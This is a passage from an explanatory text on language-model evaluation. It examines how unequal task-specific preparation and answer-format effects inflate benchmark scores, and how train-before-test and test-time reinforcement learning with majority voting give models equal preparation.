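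For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, the same replies showed anything from a gain of 30.6 points to a loss of 1.8, depending on which program scored them. Here the base model did resemble the first invented model, because it often wrote "The correct answer is B" in plain text and got no credit. When language models scored a sample of the replies instead of Lyu's program, the share due to format was 77%. Lyu generated and scored new replies using his own prompts, so the 82% isn't an estimate of how much any published result overstates the gain.

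### Gains that format can't explain

Several of these experiments also give evidence of improvement beyond format. In Wang and colleagues' study, a model trained on the sail problem with a reward for the right answer scored 7.4 points higher on MATH-500 than one rewarded for any readable answer, although both boxed their answers about equally often. The score also rose after the model had learned the format. After 60 training steps, 97% of the model's replies contained a box and it scored 69.8%. By step 1,860, slightly fewer replies had one, but the score had reached 74.0%.

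Lyu's result also failed to hold for a larger model. In Qwen2.5-32B, trained with a different version of reinforcement learning, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain, give or take roughly 20 percentage points. The base model already used the box when the prompt asked for it, so it had little left to learn about format. This is only one pair of models, and the difference from Lyu's result could come from the size, the training method or the base model.

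Open Reasoner Zero, a model trained from Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, is perhaps the best single piece of evidence that such training can teach more than the answer format. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the training raised the AIME 2025 score from 0.0% to 15.7%. The base model may have scored zero partly because of format, but the instruction-tuned version, which had already been trained to answer questions, scored only 7.3%. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the exact gap is uncertain even after averaging ten runs. But Open Reasoner Zero beat the instruction-tuned model on five of the six benchmarks compared, and unfamiliarity with the format can't easily explain that.

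Such gains can also come from training other than reinforcement learning. Wang and Heckel (2026) found in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that most fine-tuned models lost their lead once the base models had the same brief preparation, but models trained on the written reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept theirs.

### When coaching corrects a score

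Coaching makes a test score more accurate when it removes a difficulty unrelated to the subject, such as not knowing that a math answer must go in a box. But coaching inflates the score if the model learns to find answers without knowing the subject. For example, a model taught to recognize wrong options by their style could answer some science questions without knowing any science.

Whether teaching the answer format is legitimate can depend on what people want to conclude from the score. A base model that trails off before finishing a solution may have learned plenty of mathematics, so teaching it to finish corrects the score for a researcher who wants to measure that knowledge. For someone choosing a model to solve problems, finishing is part of the skill, and the low score before training was accurate. Ruling out options can also be a skill that a subject requires. A doctor comparing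 possible diagnoses needs to eliminate the wrong ones, and this counts as medical skill if the reasons come from the patient's symptoms and not from the wording of the list.

The same training can teach a model both where to put its answer and how to eliminate badly written options, so the two effects need separate checks. A tester can score the old and new models' replies with a program that accepts an answer wherever it appears, which removes any gain due only to its position. The tester can then ask the same questions without options, so that neither model can gain by eliminating the badly written ones.

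## Training on the test task: how much of newer models' advantage it explains

Practice with an answer format can add dozens of points to a model's score. Developers prepare their models to different degrees, which makes comparisons between models less reliable. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who introduced the term "training on the test task", measured how much of newer models' lead over older ones this preparation explains. In their ICLR 2025 paper, they concluded that it explains most of the lead on MMLU and GSM8K.

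### Why they don't call it malpractice

Some training on the test task is deliberate. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo put instruction data (requests paired with responses) into pretraining. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some pretraining text to look more like question answering. Training on the test task can also happen indirectly, as when the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 evaluated candidate data mixes on benchmarks.

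Researchers agree that test questions should never be in the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think using knowledge of the task is different, because pretraining only teaches a model to predict text, while people want it to answer questions and solve problems. Closing that gap is a normal aim of engineering, and a ban on using knowledge of the task would rule out useful work. They also doubt that anyone could enforce a ban, since outsiders can't reliably find out what a model trained on. They object to comparing models without accounting for differences in how much each one trained on the task.

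### Putting 56 models on one scale

The study covers 56 open base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. The researchers included only models whose technical reports mention no fine-tuning. They also needed to know how many tokens each model had trained on, to estimate the amount of computation (or "compute") that went into its pretraining:

C ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

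Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B used similar amounts of training compute, although Llama 2 70B has roughly nine times as many weights. Llama 2 70B trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²³.

The researchers divided the models at November 2023, because technical reports from around then began to mention practices such as instruction data in pretraining. They then fitted this formula to the scores on each benchmark:

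A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

- A is the model's accuracy.
- r is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU.
- c_e is the point of emergence, the logarithm of the compute at which scores begin to rise above guessing. Below it, the "max" term is zero.
- α is the gain in accuracy for each further unit of log C, or for each tenfold increase in compute if the logarithm has base 10.
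- N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones.
- θ is therefore the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

As an example with invented values, let α be 0.20, c_e be 22, θ be 0.07 and r be 0.25, with logarithms to base 10. An older model trained with 10²³ operations is one unit above the point of emergence, so its predicted accuracy is 0.20 × 1 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.45. A newer model with the same compute is predicted to reach 0.52. To match that, the older model would need another 0.07/0.20 = 0.35 units of log C, or about 2.2 times as much compute. An older model with only 10²¹ operations is below the point of emergence, so its predicted accuracy is 0.25, the same as guessing.

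The formula uses the same slope and θ for models of all sizes, so it assumes that being newer is worth the same number of points at every level of compute. It accounts for 94% of the variation in MMLU scores and 90% in GSM8K scores. Models in one family share data and methods, so the researchers treated each family as a group when testing for statistical significance.

At equal compute, newer models led by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and by 19.1 on GSM8K. Both gaps were statistically significant.

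### The same practice for every model

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material and tested them again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, or 30 million tokens. For GSM8K, they combined two collections of mathematics problems, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, with about 600,000 examples and 200 million tokens. Each model went through the material three times, so the MMLU fine-tuning came to 90 million tokens, or 0.03% of the 300 billion tokens on which the Pythia models had trained. Still, fine-tuning all the models took about 10,000 hours of computing on high-end H100 processors, compared with about 400 hours for all the testing.

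After the practice, the gap was half a percentage point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant. On MMLU, the older models were slightly ahead. The older models had gained far more than the newer ones, and many that had scored at chance level improved by ten points or more. The researchers infer that newer models had already received much of this practice during pretraining.

The MMLU material is unlikely to have taught the older models much of what the test covers. Wang and Heckel point out that it consists largely of reading-comprehension questions, whereas MMLU tests general knowledge. They see this mismatch as a weakness of the method, but it helps explain the gap, because practice at reading short passages and choosing a letter can hardly teach enough law or medicine to raise a score by seven points.

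### Recreating the gap on purpose

If newer models are ahead because they practiced the test task, practice should give older models the same lead over older models that haven't practiced. To test this, the researchers copied each older model trained with at least 7 × 10²¹ operations, the compute of the smallest newer model, and fine-tuned the copy for one pass through the practice material. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. That would be expected if only some newer models had trained on the test task. When the researchers gave both the copies and the originals a further round of practice, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

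A classifier trained to tell older models from newer ones using only compute and benchmark score was right 64.6% of the time with MMLU scores and 73.9% with GSM8K scores, where guessing would give 50%. When fine-tuned older models replaced the originals, it was right only about 52% of the time on either benchmark. The GSM8K result is stronger evidence than the MMLU result, which adds little because the classifier was poor on MMLU even before the change.

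These experiments show that practice on the test task can produce a gap as large as the one observed. The real gap could still have another cause, such as a better pretraining method that happened to raise scores by the same amount.

### The same questions in another format

To narrow down the cause, the researchers changed only the test format. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are usually scored in the cloze format, which doesn't list the answer options. In this format, newer and older models with equal compute differed by 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag, and neither difference was significant. When the researchers presented the same items in the style of MMLU, with four lettered options, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. After the researchers trained all the models on the MMLU material, the differences shrank to 1.4 and 0.9 points.

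The reverse change, scoring MMLU in the cloze format, reduced the gap between newer and older models to 0.8 points, which was no longer significant.

Leaked test questions would have produced a different pattern. A model that has memorized the answer to an ARC question should give that answer a high probability with or without a list of options, so a lead that came from leaks should appear in both formats. The newer models' lead appeared only with lettered options. Leaked copies with lettered options could be an exception, if a model memorized only the letter. But the gap also closed after older models were trained on questions from other benchmarks, which would be a coincidence if the newer models' lead came from memorized letters. The researchers don't rule out contamination, but they conclude that training on the test task may matter more.

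The cloze result for MMLU is weaker evidence than those for ARC and HellaSwag that newer models know no more than older ones. Many MMLU questions make little sense without their options, and models that Lee and colleagues tested scored only about 41% to 50% in cloze format, against 60% or more with lettered options. Scores on such an unsuitable test bunch together near the bottom, which can make real differences in knowledge look smaller than they are. ARC and HellaSwag have less of this problem because cloze is their usual format.

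GSM8K has no answer options to add or remove, and the researchers ran no comparable check on it. Format can still affect GSM8K scores. *EvE* (2026), a paper on a training algorithm, reports that one base model scored 27.9% when the scoring program required answers in the benchmark's own notation, and 73.5% when it accepted other forms. That difference is more than twice the gap between newer and older models. But training on 600,000 worked problems may also teach some mathematics, so we can't tell from the equal GSM8K scores afterwards how much of the gap was due to format.

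### Rankings, families and progress

Giving all 56 models equal practice on the test task changed their rankings. On MMLU, the average model moved 4.8 places and one moved 16. On GSM8K, the average move was 7.7 places and the largest was 21.

Giving models the same practice also changed comparisons between families. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared three families that had probably had very different amounts of practice before release. Pythia was trained on a curated collection of texts with few test-like tasks, Llama 2 mostly on web pages, and Qwen 1.5 on a mix that included instruction data. As released, Qwen 1.5 scored highest at every level of compute, and no Pythia model did better than guessing. After the same practice, all three families followed nearly the same curve, so compute mattered much more than the choice of family. A developer who saw only the original scores might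 have wrongly concluded that making Pythia larger was pointless.

The researchers suggest that practice on test tasks may also explain part of the success of "high-quality" training data. The filter behind DCLM-Baseline, for example, used a popular fine-tuning data set as one of its examples of good text, so it may have favoured pages that resemble those tasks.

The researchers plotted the best scores reached at each level of compute, drawing one curve for the older models and another for all the models. They measured progress since November 2023 as the area between the two curves. Practice reduced this area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K, so most of the apparent progress per unit of compute had come from preparation.

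The cost of using a model also matters, and this measure leaves it out. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B after similar amounts of pretraining compute, but it has a ninth of the weights, so it is much cheaper to run and fine-tune.

The remaining progress may also be small only because the models were small. None of the newer models in the study had more than 20 billion weights. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain, and their experiments suggest that much of the rest appears only with more compute. If the same is true of improvements since 2023, a single θ estimated mostly from small models would understate the progress in large models.

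Later estimates of progress still start from benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks and, using the first LLaMA family as its reference, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about fivefold each year (95% interval, twofold to tenfold). Unequal test preparation could inflate this estimate, although averaging over many benchmarks limits the influence of any single format.

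### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models show almost no sign of it and larger ones suddenly do well. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right and one with 13 billion got 8%, but one with 175 billion got 80%. Jumps like this worry people because tests on small models don't predict them.

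MMLU and GSM8K both show the pattern. The older models' MMLU scores stay near chance until training compute C reaches about 10²² operations, the amount used for Pythia 6.9B, and then climb. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested these models repeatedly during fine-tuning and estimated the point of emergence each time. They also fitted a straight line to accuracy against log C. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in scores that this line explains.

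| Benchmark | Practice examples | Compute at emergence | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| MMLU | 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| MMLU | 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| MMLU | 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.52 |
| GSM8K | 16,000 | 9.1 × 10²¹ | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 64,000 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 320,000 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 0.86 |

After training on 64,000 practice questions, models began to score above chance on MMLU with about one twenty-third of the compute previously needed, at the scale of Pythia 410M. A straight line fits the scores better after this training, largely because the flat stretch at the start is shorter. The better fit lets developers predict how a large model will do from much smaller ones.

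Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had earlier argued that abilities seem to appear suddenly because accuracy gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right, and that smoother measures would show steady improvement. One such measure is the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the model gives to each option. But performance on MMLU still rose sharply when measured by the Brier score, as did performance on ARC and HellaSwag with lettered options. In the cloze format, ARC and HellaSwag showed no sudden rise, even when scored by accuracy. On these benchmarks, the ability to answer multiple-choice questions seems to appear suddenly at around 10²² operations, while the underlying knowledge seems to grow more steadily.

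*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced the last layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random numbers and retrained the model on ordinary text mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this from 80 random starting points. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, some models stayed near 0% because they never learned to give a valid letter, while the others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. When it made up more than 20%, all 80 scored roughly 25% or better. Larger models did so consistently with less MMLU data, so adding practice questions had much the same effect as making the model larger.

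*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) likewise found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in smaller models, and used this shift to predict emergence in models with up to four times as much compute. But the researchers say they don't understand why the shift happens. Fine-tuning might reveal an ability the small model already had, or it might speed up the learning of a new one.

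It would be a mistake to attribute all emergence to training on the test task. The survey cites a list of 137 abilities that researchers have described as emergent, and performance on some of them, such as modular arithmetic, jumps even on measures that give partial credit. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied a few benchmarks, and their best evidence concerns multiple-choice questions.

### What the causal claim assumes

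In an appendix, the researchers try to estimate how much of the gap between newer and older models comes from preparation. They assume that a model's date affects its score in three ways: through its compute, through how much it trained on the test task, and directly, through other changes such as better designs or data. Nobody can observe the amount of preparation, but fine-tuning every model on plenty of task data should make them all equally prepared. Any gap that remains is then the direct effect, and the part that fine-tuning removes is the indirect effect of preparation.

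| Effect of being newer, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Through training on the test task | 7.1 (standard error 1.8) | 16.8 (3.2) |
| Directly | −0.4 (0.9) | 0.0 (3.2) |

Given the standard errors, we can't fully rule out a direct effect. A rough 95% interval for it runs from −2.2 to 1.4 points on MMLU, so little of the seven-point gap can be due to anything other than training on the test task. On GSM8K, the interval runs from about −6 to 6 points, so real improvements could account for up to a third of the nineteen-point gap.

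The analysis is also valid only if fine-tuning after pretraining has about the same effect as mixing similar material into pretraining. The classifier could not distinguish fine-tuned older models from newer ones, which gives this assumption some support, but it compared them only on compute and score.

A more demanding assumption is saturation, meaning that practice stops helping once a model has had enough. Without saturation, a newer model that had already practised in pretraining would still benefit from that earlier practice after every model received the same extra amount. As evidence, the researchers point out that the older models caught up, but this is also the result they want to explain. The older models would also have caught up if heavy fine-tuning had hidden a real advantage of the newer ones.

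### Could heavy fine-tuning hide real differences?

After fine-tuning, models trained with more compute still scored much higher on MMLU, and compute predicted scores better than before, with R² rising from 0.94 to 0.99. If fine-tuning had erased real differences in ability, this relation should have weakened.

However, the method also nearly erased a second gap. At equal compute, models trained on both English and Chinese had led models trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and after fine-tuning the difference was about one point. The researchers take this as evidence that their finding is robust, and grouping the models by language does overlap with grouping them by age. But the same result would appear if fine-tuning removed every advantage that doesn't come from compute, including real ones.

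*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) gives an example of how practising for a benchmark can hide differences between models. The researchers fine-tuned language models to predict people's choices in Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments. Before fine-tuning, larger models did better on both Psych-101 and experiments outside it. Afterwards, their advantage had nearly vanished on Psych-101 but was mostly intact on the outside experiments, where it was about seven times as large as on Psych-101. The practice and the test came from the same collection, so they matched more closely than MMLU and its practice material do. Still, equal MMLU scores after practice don't guarantee that two models would do equally well on something they haven't practised.

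Fine-tuning can also do harm, and perhaps more harm to newer models. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that longer pretraining makes a model's weights more sensitive to later changes, so the same fine-tuning can leave it worse off. Newer models tend to have trained for longer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw accuracy fall after fine-tuning for the Qwen 2 models, Gemma 7B, Olmo 7B, Olmo 1.7 7B and Llama 3 8B, all of which belong to the newer group. They repeated the fine-tuning for these models with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) ten times smaller.

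To check for bias, the researchers tried five learning rates and gave each newer model the one that produced its best MMLU score, while the older models kept their original settings. The estimated gap moved from half a point in favour of the older models to half a point in favour of the newer ones, which is still not significant. Poor settings therefore don't explain the result on MMLU, but the question remains open for GSM8K because the researchers ran this check only on the multiple-choice material.

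The choice of practice data is another source of uncertainty. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four data sets, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the data set. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used far more examples and gave every model the same ones, so a poor choice would lower all the scores. But they used only one collection of practice data for each kind of task, so their experiment wouldn't have revealed whether some data sets suit older models better than newer ones.

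### Chat models and harder benchmarks

Most people use instruction-tuned models, which have already been trained to answer questions. The researchers repeated the comparison with 36 of these and found slightly smaller gaps between older and newer models, of 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K. After the models received equal training on the test task, the gaps were 0.1 and 2.7 points. The researchers think early chat models were behind because developers in early and mid-2023 trained them to please users in conversation. Meta's report on Llama 2, for instance, gives no benchmark results for the chat versions. Developers later began to train for benchmarks during instruction tuning too.

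The results are more mixed on five harder benchmarks from the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MuSR, BBH (a collection of reasoning tasks) and MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in MATH). The researchers reused the models they had already fine-tuned and added no practice specific to these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Lead of newer models, in points | Difference after practice |
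|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

All five leads were statistically significant before the practice. They were small partly because the best and worst models' scores are closer together on these tests. Relative to that range, the leads on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MuSR were about as large as the lead on MMLU.

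GPQA and MuSR fit the researchers' explanation well. The leaderboard's maintainers chose them because they were unlikely to be contaminated: access to GPQA's questions is restricted, and MuSR was new. Newer models still had a lead on both, and practice with other multiple-choice questions removed it. Using a new or restricted benchmark therefore does not protect against unequal preparation.

On MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5, a significant lead remained. The researchers suspect that the practice was too unlike the tests. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while the practice questions mostly had four, so the models had little experience of answering with letters beyond D. When the researchers randomly removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, the lead was 4.9 points before practice and 1.6 afterwards, which was no longer significant. This supports their suspicion for MMLU-Pro, although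 about a third of the lead remained.

On MATH, practice removed only about a fifth of newer models' lead. This may be because MATH problems contain many more typeset equations than the practice material did, or because newer models have become better at difficult mathematics. The data fit either explanation, and the researchers have no test for MATH that would distinguish them. The finding that practice accounts for nearly the whole lead therefore holds for MMLU and GSM8K, but not for every benchmark they tried.

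### What later models add

All the models in the study date from June 2024 or earlier. Since then, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning and on long written reasoning, which these base models had little or no training in. We therefore can't infer from the study's figures how much of a current model's lead comes from preparation.

In the closest later test, by Wang and Heckel, most fine-tuned models lost their lead after equal preparation. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other groups had trained further for reasoning led the base model by 27 points on average, though poor testing of the base model may account for some of that. After the preparation, the average lead almost vanished. The model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed ahead, so a model can keep an advantage after equal preparation when it has learned something that brief practice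 doesn't teach.

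## Giving every model the same preparation before the test

Equal practice nearly closed the gap between older and newer models on MMLU and GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that experiment, turned the idea into a general testing method called train-before-test. The tester gives every model the same task-specific training before testing it. The score measures model potential, which is a model's performance after this training.

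### Sixty-one models, trained 24 times over

The study covers 61 open models from six families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi), with between 70 million and 14 billion weights. Some are base models and others are instruction-tuned. For each of 24 benchmarks, the researchers treated every model the same way:

1. They took up to 50,000 examples from the benchmark's own training set and kept up to 1,000 others for validation.
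2. They fine-tuned the model for five passes through the examples, and repeated this with three learning rates. To save memory, they trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones frozen.
3. They kept the version that did best on the validation examples.
4. They tested that version on the benchmark's test questions, with no solved examples in the prompt.

This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. In the rare cases where fine-tuning didn't help, mostly among the smallest models, the researchers used the original score.

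They selected the benchmarks more strictly than the models. From a popular testing package, they took the 37 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples. Nine of these require the model to write out its answer, which makes testing slow and is too hard for the smallest models, so they kept only two of them, GSM8K and the question-answering set NQ-Open. From the other 28, they dropped five because fine-tuning failed to help more than a fifth of the models. They dropped one more because, before fine-tuning, it ranked the models in roughly the opposite order to almost every other benchmark.

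Leaving out the five benchmarks where fine-tuning often failed favours the method, since training that has no effect can't make rankings more consistent. The remaining 24 are mostly multiple choice, and none of them tests programming or long tasks.

### Do the benchmarks agree on which model is better?

If scores reflect general ability, two benchmarks should rank models in much the same order. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time:

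τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Suppose one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. The benchmarks order two of the six pairs differently (A and B, C and D) and the other four the same way, so Kendall's τ is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

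The 24 benchmarks form 276 pairs. Under direct evaluation, the average τ across these pairs was 0.52, so two benchmarks typically put about 76% of the pairs of models in the same order. After equal preparation, the average rose to 0.76, or 88% of pairs of models, which halved the share that two benchmarks ordered differently. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

| Rankings compared | τ, direct evaluation | τ, train-before-test |
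|---|---|---|
| All models, all benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open with the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K with MathQA | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Benchmarks with over 2,000 test questions | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Pythia models only | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Yi models only | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Models with 7 to 8 billion weights | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Models with 9 to 10 billion weights | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Chance doesn't explain the improvement. It was at least as large on benchmarks with big test sets, and it remained when the researchers counted two models as tied unless their scores differed significantly. The improvement also doesn't depend on careful tuning. In the first version of the study, from July 2025, Zhang and colleagues used one fixed set of training settings and still found a rise from 0.51 to 0.74.

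More preparation also brought more agreement. With five solved examples in the prompt, a weak form of preparation, the average τ was 0.61, between the figures for no preparation and for fine-tuning. We would expect this if unequal preparation had caused much of the disagreement.

### Perplexity and the single factor

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Many researchers had stopped using it to compare models because it seemed mostly unrelated to benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues measured it on text from 2025 (Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and abstracts of scientific papers), which none of the models could have seen in training. They left out the Gemma models because the testing software measures their perplexity unreliably.

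Under direct evaluation, the average τ between perplexity rankings and benchmark rankings was 0.48. It rose to 0.74 when the researchers fine-tuned the models before both measurements. The perplexity of base models before fine-tuning also predicted their benchmark rankings afterward, with a τ of 0.78. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning reveals an order that already existed. For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text while raising their benchmark scores.

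The researchers also applied principal component analysis to a table of all the scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. This method finds one number per model that, multiplied by a weight for each benchmark, reproduces as much of the variation in the table as possible. This number accounted for 70% of the variation under direct evaluation and 86% after equal preparation, or 93% among the Qwen models alone. This number rises with the amount of computation used in pretraining.

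This agreement doesn't show that language models have one general ability and that the rest is preparation, because the models differ greatly in size. The largest has 200 times as many weights as the smallest, and almost any sensible test would rank it higher. When Zhang and colleagues compared only models of similar size, agreement was much lower. Among models with 7 to 8 billion weights, two benchmarks still ranked about 36% of model pairs in opposite orders after equal preparation. Rankings of the Yi models, which had similar amounts of pretraining compute, hardly agreed more than before. Rankings of the Pythia models, which were trained on the same amount of text and differ mainly in size, became almost the same across benchmarks.

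The researchers expected this, because removing differences in size removes most of what distinguishes the models. It is still a serious limit for buyers, who usually choose among models they can afford to run. Those models tend to be similar in size, so the method helps buyers only modestly. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (Zhang, 2026) leaves open what the single factor is, noting that data quality and model design may contribute alongside scale.

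### Preparation without a training set

Many newer benchmarks, such as AIME, have no training set, so anyone training models for them has to find practice problems elsewhere. Wang and Heckel therefore devised a method that needs only one labelled example.

In the first stage, the model practises on that example by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right answer. This teaches it what kind of answer the task requires. In the second stage, the model practises on the benchmark's test questions without the answer key. It answers each question 32 times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Suppose 14 of the 32 attempts give 7, ten give 8 and the others are scattered. Training then makes the attempts that gave 7 more likely and the rest less likely, even if the right answer is 8. Wang and Heckel took this second stage from *TTRL* (2025), which introduced majority voting as a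 reward.

A majority vote gives a model no information about which answers are right, and it can do harm. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. When a wrong answer wins, training makes the model give it more often, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin.

Wilson (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, proposes a reason why the method usually works anyway. He compared how a model's weights change when it is trained on majority votes and when it is trained on true answers. In five models, the changes pointed in the same direction, because mistakes on different questions pushed the weights in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the true labels also preserved this direction, but reversing the same share according to a common rule destroyed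 it. The changes matched only for single training steps, and models trained on true answers still performed better by the end of training.

Wang and Heckel's first stage guards against this kind of systematic error. When they used the majority vote without that stage on a clinical benchmark, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up with 25.0% accuracy and diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because giving the same answer every time is an easy way to match the majority.

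With both stages, the method made model rankings on different benchmarks agree more, much as fine-tuning had. The correlation between rankings on GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91 (on a different scale from Kendall's τ). Rankings on GSM8K and a close variant of it already agreed and stayed the same.

### What happened to the reasoning models' lead

Wang and Heckel then applied the method to models that other groups had trained to reason, mostly starting from Qwen2.5-Math. The models with 7 billion weights had led their base model by an average of 27 points, but that lead almost vanished, and the base model beat several of the models trained from it. The remaining leads were also small across the four mathematics benchmarks they tried, at both 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights.

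Better testing may account for much of that change, because the starting scores came from published papers with different test set-ups, while Wang and Heckel measured the later scores themselves. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested models under a common set-up, the lead on MATH-500 was only 12 to 15 points.

The results for Llama models show both effects. One base model with 3 billion weights had a published score of 0.6% on MATH-500, and a version trained by reinforcement learning had 50.0%. After equal preparation, the base model scored 40.5% and the trained version 46.3%. The base model gained 40 points without seeing any new answers beyond one example, which suggests that its original score gave almost no information about its mathematical ability. But the trained version still led by nearly six points, and on the harder OlympiadBench it solved almost a third more problems (12.5% against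 9.6%).

The length limit may also have hidden some differences. Wang and Heckel cut off answers at 3,072 tokens, or 2,500 during practice for OlympiadBench. Reinforcement learning often teaches models to write more. In one later experiment on competition problems, a model's average answer grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,500 during such training. A model whose advantage comes from longer reasoning can't show its full advantage under a 3,072-token limit.

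Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, or trained on its written reasoning, kept their lead even after every model got the same preparation. The method therefore doesn't erase every difference between models, as some had worried heavy fine-tuning would.

### Diagnosis from a patient's file

In the clinical benchmark, MIMIC-CDM, the model diagnoses a patient from their history, physical examination, laboratory results and imaging reports. It has no training set, and making one would require doctors to label cases. Wang and Heckel used the version in which the model receives all the information at once.

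As released, Gemma-3-1B was right in 21.9% of cases, which is worse than guessing, but it reached 42.3% after preparation. MedGemma-3-4B, which Google had already trained on medical material, rose from 69.4% to 86%. After preparation, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights scored close to human doctors.

These gains suggest that the models knew more medicine than their first scores indicated, but they don't show that the models are ready to diagnose patients. The preparation used the same cases as the test, and a model could improve partly by learning which diagnoses are common among them. The method hasn't been tested on a harder version of the benchmark, in which the model has to decide which examinations to order.

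### Practising on the real paper without the answer key

Suppose a teacher gets next week's exam questions but not the answers. The class attempts every question many times, votes on the answers and practises the most common ones. Any school would call this cheating because it uses the test's own questions. Mehrens and Kaminski put practice on the actual test at the unethical end of their ranking. If a developer secretly trained a model this way and published the score, readers would rightly object.

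Wang and Heckel openly give every model the same preparation, which removes the unfairness. But equal treatment alone doesn't make the scores informative. In Koretz's vocabulary example, every applicant got the same lesson on the 40 words, and the ranking was worthless afterwards. That lesson included the meanings of the words, whereas the majority vote supplies no answers, so a model can only become more consistent about answers it could already give. Similarly, an applicant who sees the 40 words a day early but has no dictionary and nobody to ask can't learn what "vilipend" means.

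A model could still adapt to the particular questions. To check this, Wang and Heckel split MATH-500 into two random halves of 250 problems, then trained several small Qwen and Llama models on one half and tested them on both. Accuracy was only slightly lower on the unseen half than on the practised half. It would have been much lower if the models had merely settled on answers to the practised questions.

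The check addresses the narrow concern about specific questions, but it can't show that the gains extend to other tests, because both halves come from the same benchmark and share its style and subjects. In Qualls's terms, few of the particulars in the second half are unfamiliar, even though the questions are new.

Contamination is another problem that a random split can't detect. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete many MATH-500 problems from their opening words, which they take as evidence that the problems were in its training data. A model that has memorized much of MATH-500 has probably memorized about as much of each half, and practice on either half could help it recall both. This is less of a concern for the Llama models in the check, since Wu and colleagues found far less memorization in the Llama model they tested.

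A tester can avoid the problem by training on half the questions and reporting the score on the other half. A large benchmark would still have enough questions for a precise score, but AIME would have only 15 per year, which is too few. Using questions written after the models' release would also deal with memorization.

### Practical objections

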